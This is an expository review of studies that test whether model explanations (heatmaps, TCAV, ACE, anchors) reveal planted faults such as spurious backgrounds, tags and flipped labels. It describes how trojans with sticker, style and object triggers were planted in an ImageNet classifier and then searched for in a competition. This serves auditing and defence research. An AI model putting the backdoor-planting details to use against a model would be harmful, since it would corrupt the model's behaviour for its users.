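*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested heatmaps on faults in the training data, the model's weights and the inputs. To create one fault in the data, the researchers pasted every bird onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network could then tell empty skies from empty forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

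The researchers compared the heatmap for an animal on its background with the heatmap for the background alone. They used a visual similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. All 15 heatmap methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, which suggests that the heatmaps reflected the fault.

In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and used heatmaps to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely don't sell it) to 5 (definitely sell it). For three heatmap methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

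Heatmaps were worse at revealing wrong training labels. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels and found that the heatmap for a training image looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they saw its wrong predictions.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined how methods including TCAV perform when nobody suspects the fault. Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the original one on TCAV. The models estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands, graded arthritis from X-rays of knees, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The planted signals were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background, each paired with a single class. The tag, for example,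 appeared on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a model relied on a signal, the researchers took images without it that the model did not assign to the linked class, k. They added the signal and measured

spurious score = P(f(x with the signal) = k).

If adding the tag to 500 X-rays of older children changes the model's answer to "pre-puberty" for 440 of them, the score is 0.88. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

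They then compared explanations in three ways:

- For a known fault, they compared the faulty model's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal explanation that points only to the signal.
- For an unknown fault, they compared the faulty and normal models' explanations of images without the signal. If these are alike, an auditor who has only such images gets no warning.
- For false alarms, they checked whether the normal model's explanations of images with the signal also seemed to blame it.

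Heatmaps highlighted a known tag fairly well for faulty models, which relied on it, but often highlighted it for normal models too. On the bone-age X-rays, the faulty model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to the ideal explanation, and the normal model's had 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog pictures, the simplest heatmap method scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the normal one, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model used it.

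For TCAV, the concepts were the bones a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and the finger joints, plus the planted signals. The researchers compared sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max_s |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

Here F₁(s) and F₂(s) are the shares of scores in each set that are at most s. The test detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, and it raised no false alarm for the normal model. It missed reliance on the blur even when they tested for it, although the spurious score had confirmed that the model relied on the blur.

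When the researchers left out the planted signal, the scores for the ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between the faulty and normal models. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but an auditor who tested only medical concepts would have had no reason to suspect a tag.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew about the possible spurious signals. A control group saw only predictions, and another group saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. Each cell gives the median rating for the normal model first and the faulty model second.

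| Explanation | Not told about the signals | Told about the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only participants who used TCAV and knew about the signals rejected the faulty model. The median ratings support TCAV less strongly than this suggests. Participants with TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one whether or not they knew about the signals, and so did participants with heatmaps. Informed participants with TCAV also gave the normal model a median of only 3, so part of their low rating for the faulty model may reflect general caution.

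*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown faults, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective" at detecting them.

### Trojans in an image classifier

A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a network that recognises the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Four triggers were stickers, such as a smiley face that made the network label any picture "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as the texture of jellybeans spread over the whole picture. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label the picture "cicada".

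The researchers altered about one training image in 3,000 for each sticker or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points in total, a drop that an auditor without the original network could not have measured. The network misclassified images with the stickers or styles at least 82 per cent of the time, and images with the objects between 31 and 43 per cent of the time.

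Heatmaps did poorly even on images where the sticker was clearly visible. Of 16 methods, only occlusion consistently located the sticker better than a simple edge detector. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and measures the effect on the output.

The other tools create pictures of possible triggers and need no images that contain one. Several of them are adversarial searches with a different threat model. An adversarial patch starts as random noise. The program pastes it at random positions on many images and follows the gradient to change it until the network gives the target answer. The result often looks like coloured static. A variant changes an image generator's internal numbers instead of the pixels, so the patch looks more like a real object and a person may be able to name it.

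To test whether these pictures helped people, Casper and colleagues recruited 1,000 participants. Each saw the output of one tool, or of all nine together, and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Participants using the best single tool chose correctly 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing. If those who didn't recognise a trigger guessed at random, about 42 per cent recognised it. Participants who saw the output of all nine tools did better still, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool helped people identify the styles.

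Every question had a correct answer, so the survey could not measure false alarms. Participants never had to decide whether a clean network contained a trojan, which an auditor would have to do. The researchers also warn that networks tend to learn trojans strongly, which may make them easier to find than naturally occurring faults.

One of their tools found faults that nobody had planted. It makes synthetic patches that fool a network, looks for real photographs that produce similar activations, and checks which of them also fool the network. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope could change the answer to "carton", and pasting a young child into a picture of a tandem bicycle could change it to "tricycle". The researchers think these errors reflect biases in the training pictures.

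Such faults were common between similar classes. The tool selected ten photographs for each of 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, and 6.9 per cent of these photographs fooled the network on at least half of the pictures tested. Only one photograph in 1,000 did so for pairs of clothing and traffic classes. These pairs were chosen because a car must not mistake a pedestrian for something else. Adversarial search can therefore find real faults if the threat model allows changes as large as a pasted object.

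### Four secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing discovery. The network also contained four trojans whose secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five teams tried to guess the triggers, using any method they liked, and two guessed all four. One used an improved version of the adversarial patch generator, and the other, Angus Nicolson, used TextCAVs, a variant of TCAV.

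TextCAVs replaces the probe set with words. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same form, turns a word such as "carrot" into a list of numbers. A linear layer converts this list into a direction in the target network's activations. TextCAVs then calculates the sensitivity as in TCAV. An auditor can test thousands of words this way without collecting photographs.

Nicolson picked out the suspicious words by comparing the network with a clean one. Suppose that, for the class "drum", the sensitivity to "drumstick" is 2.0 in the suspect network and 1.9 in the clean one, while the sensitivity to "carrot" is 0.9 and 0.1. "Drumstick" has the higher sensitivity in the suspect network, but "carrot" ranks first when the words are ordered by the difference between the two networks. Another team, whose method made no such comparison, guessed "boxing gloves" as the trigger for "punching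 bag", which is a natural association and not the planted one.

This is the best evidence that a concept method can find a fault when the auditor doesn't know what the fault is, but the conditions were favourable. The entrants knew that the network contained trojans and only had to identify the triggers. They could also use a clean network trained for the same task, which an auditor of a commercial skin-lesion classifier will rarely have. The auditor might compare the classifier with a similar public model instead, but some of the differences between the two would then come from their training data. Style triggers remained hard to identify in the competition, so the researchers had no reason to change their view of them.

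### Shortcuts of different strengths

Researchers have planted the same fault at several strengths in some recent experiments. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes adding a watermark to a growing share of zebra pictures. Its method, which combines heatmaps from many images, clearly showed the watermark once about 15 per cent of the pictures had it. At that point the network still used features such as the eyes, and it relied heavily on the watermark only at higher shares.

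*Hide and Seek* (2026) tested whether the average size of concept scores increased as the model relied more on the shortcut, using 11 rates from 0 to 100 per cent. For TCAV, the correlation was 0.27 on pictures of faces and −0.42 on everyday scenes. For the paper's own method, it was 0.85 and 0.82, respectively.

With 11 points, a correlation must be above about 0.60 or below about −0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so neither TCAV result differs clearly from zero. The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, and the comparison comes from people promoting a rival method. But the result fits the earlier finding that TCAV scores are a poor guide to the size of an effect.

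None of the planted-fault tests described here used anchors. Lopardo and colleagues came closest by analysing anchors on word-counting classifiers whose workings they knew. An auditor could run a planted-fault test on a loan model by training one copy to refuse everyone from a certain postcode and another copy without that fault. The faulty copy would refuse an applicant from that postcode even if the clean copy would accept them. The postcode alone is enough to ensure that refusal, so the anchor search would probably return it.

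To find the fault, the auditor would first have to compute an anchor for an applicant from the postcode. If one applicant in 500 comes from there, a random sample of 100 applicants has an 18 per cent chance of including one, and a sample of 500 has a 63 per cent chance. An auditor who chose only refusals that looked surprising would probably find the fault sooner.

### Letting a program choose the concepts

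*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) responds to the objection that TCAV can test only the concepts somebody thought of. Its method, ACE, finds candidate concepts in the images of a class:

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize every segment, run it through the network and record its activations at a late layer.
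3. Group the segments into 25 clusters with similar activations, and keep the 40 segments closest to the centre of each.
4. Discard clusters that come from only a few images.
5. Calculate a TCAV score for each remaining cluster.

The 50 images yield 7,250 segments, but a person has to look at no more than 25 groups of them. Thirty participants found most groups easy to interpret. They correctly picked the odd one out of six segments 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent of the time for concepts labelled by hand. When they described a concept in one word, 56 per cent on average chose the same word or a synonym.

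ACE also found a probable spurious correlation in a widely used ImageNet network, where the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers looked at 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. They also placed segments of the top concepts at random on a blank image, and the network still recognised basketball from the jerseys. This second test supports the finding because it checks the network's prediction directly, without relying on the TCAV score.

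Adebayo and colleagues ran ACE's segmentation step on images containing their three planted signals. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25 per cent of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A blurred background has no outline to cut along, so segmentation is unlikely to separate it from the rest of the image.

ACE can also miss rare concepts. If 13 per cent of melanoma photographs contain a ruler, a sample of 50 will include about six or seven photographs with one. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, or if it has more than 50 segments and they come from more than a quarter of the images. A cluster from fewer images needs more than 100 segments, so each photograph with a ruler would have to contribute about 15 similar segments of the ruler. ACE could easily discard the ruler as unimportant before anyone saw it. An auditor can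 relax these rules but will then have more meaningless clusters to examine.

Later methods change how the program finds concepts. The 2022 review *Concept Embedding Analysis* divides them into those that cluster activations, as ACE does, and those that use matrix factorisation, which breaks a table of activations into a few recurring patterns. A direct successor to ACE, by Yeh and colleagues, adds criteria for choosing the clusters. These methods can widen an auditor's search, but a person still has to recognise what a cluster or pattern means and decide whether it is a legitimate reason for the prediction.

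Once a program has suggested a shortcut, the auditor can confirm it with labelled data. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text by looking at cases where the suspected cue and the correct label disagree. Suppose the cue is a famous director's name, which the model may treat as a sign of a positive film review. Among negative reviews, the model wrongly predicts "positive" for 60 of the 400 that contain the name and for 200 of the 4,000 that don't. The rates are 15 and 5 per cent, and the usual test for comparing two proportions gives

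z = (0.15 − 0.05) / √(0.059 × 0.941 × (1/400 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 8.1.

Such a difference would almost never arise by chance. But negative reviews that mention the director may also contain more praise, so the auditor should remove the name from the 60 reviews and count how many of the classifier's answers change. *UNMASK* likewise treats the comparison as a screening step before it alters any text.

### How many queries an explanation saves

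Explanations could also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies this mathematically for an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model uses a particular feature, such as sex. The auditor sends inputs to the model's owner, who returns a prediction and an explanation for each.

Take pairs of inputs that are the same except for this feature. The feature's sensitivity, s, is the share of pairs for which the model gives two different predictions. The auditor has to say "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if s is above ε, and always say "no" if s is zero. (This ε is a threshold for sensitivity, not a perturbation budget.)

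The simplest method tests random pairs, much like changing only the race entry in the model of repeat arrests. If s is above ε, the chance of missing the effect in n pairs is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn),

so ln(1/δ)/ε pairs are enough. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 pairs, or 600 queries. This works for any model and needs no explanations.

An auditor who knows that the model is linear can do better. Such a model predicts sign(w · x + b), so it uses a feature only if that feature's weight in w is not zero. Some explanations reveal the weights in very few queries. For example, a counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input with a different prediction, and for a linear model the change from the original input is parallel to w. Suppose the model computes 3a + 4b − 10 and ignores a third feature, c. From the input (3, 2, 5), the nearest point on the boundary is (2.16, 0.88, 5).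 Only a and b have changed, so a single query shows that the model uses those two features and ignores c.

Anchors reveal much less in the worst case. Without explanations, an auditor can learn a linear model of d features with on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, by choosing each query to rule out as many of the remaining possible weights as it can. Yadav and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for auditing with anchors. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the number of queries needed for random testing by ten, but log(1/ε) by only 1.5.

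An anchor can be true and still give the auditor no information beyond the prediction itself. Suppose an auditor knows that a model approves every applicant whose income reaches some threshold, but not what the threshold is. The model approves an applicant who earns 60,000 euros. The anchor "income of at least 60,000 euros" has perfect precision, but the auditor could already infer from the approval that everyone earning at least that much would be approved. The anchor "income of at least 45,000 euros" would have shown that the threshold is no higher than 45,000.

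With more features, the worst-case anchor for an input x contains only multiples of x. If b = 0, then for any positive λ,

w · (λx) = λ(w · x),

which has the same sign as w · x whatever the weights are. The prediction for x therefore already implies the prediction for every point in the anchor, and the anchor rules out no further weights.

A search that prefers high coverage should usually return more useful results. Yadav and colleagues tested this on data about income, forest cover and credit defaults. They drew a fixed-size box around each query, sampled up to 30 points in it with the same prediction, and used these as extra labelled examples. On the income data, this method reached a lower error in the estimated weights than the version without anchors, using less than half as many queries.

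However, the boxes did not come from the anchor algorithm, and every point in them had the right label. With a real anchor of 95 per cent precision, an average of 1.5 of the 30 points would have the wrong label, which could make the auditor rule out the true weights. The experiment shows that information about a region can save queries, but not how many queries an auditor would save with anchors from current software.

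For decision trees, the explanation was the list of questions that led to the prediction. On the income data, an auditor with these lists needed an average of 11 queries to find that a tree with 188 nodes used sex, compared with 248 for random testing. On the credit data, the figures for the largest tree were 54 and 905. In all these results, the auditor had already named the feature to look for, so they show how explanations speed up confirming a suspicion, but not whether they speed up discovering an unsuspected problem.

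### Who produces the explanations

A party that controls the model or the data can manipulate the explanations an auditor receives, so an auditor should not accept finished explanations from a developer as independent evidence. The auditor should choose the inputs, the probe images and the source of altered inputs, and run the explanation software. For cases where the developer won't release the model, Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party hold it and answer the auditor's queries.

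An auditor can check an anchor supplied by the developer by sampling inputs that satisfy the rule, provided the predictions are genuine. Estimating the anchor's precision to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 samples by Hoeffding's inequality. Random testing at ε = 0.01 takes 600 queries to find out whether the model uses a suspected feature, so an auditor who doubts the developer's explanations is better off testing the feature directly.
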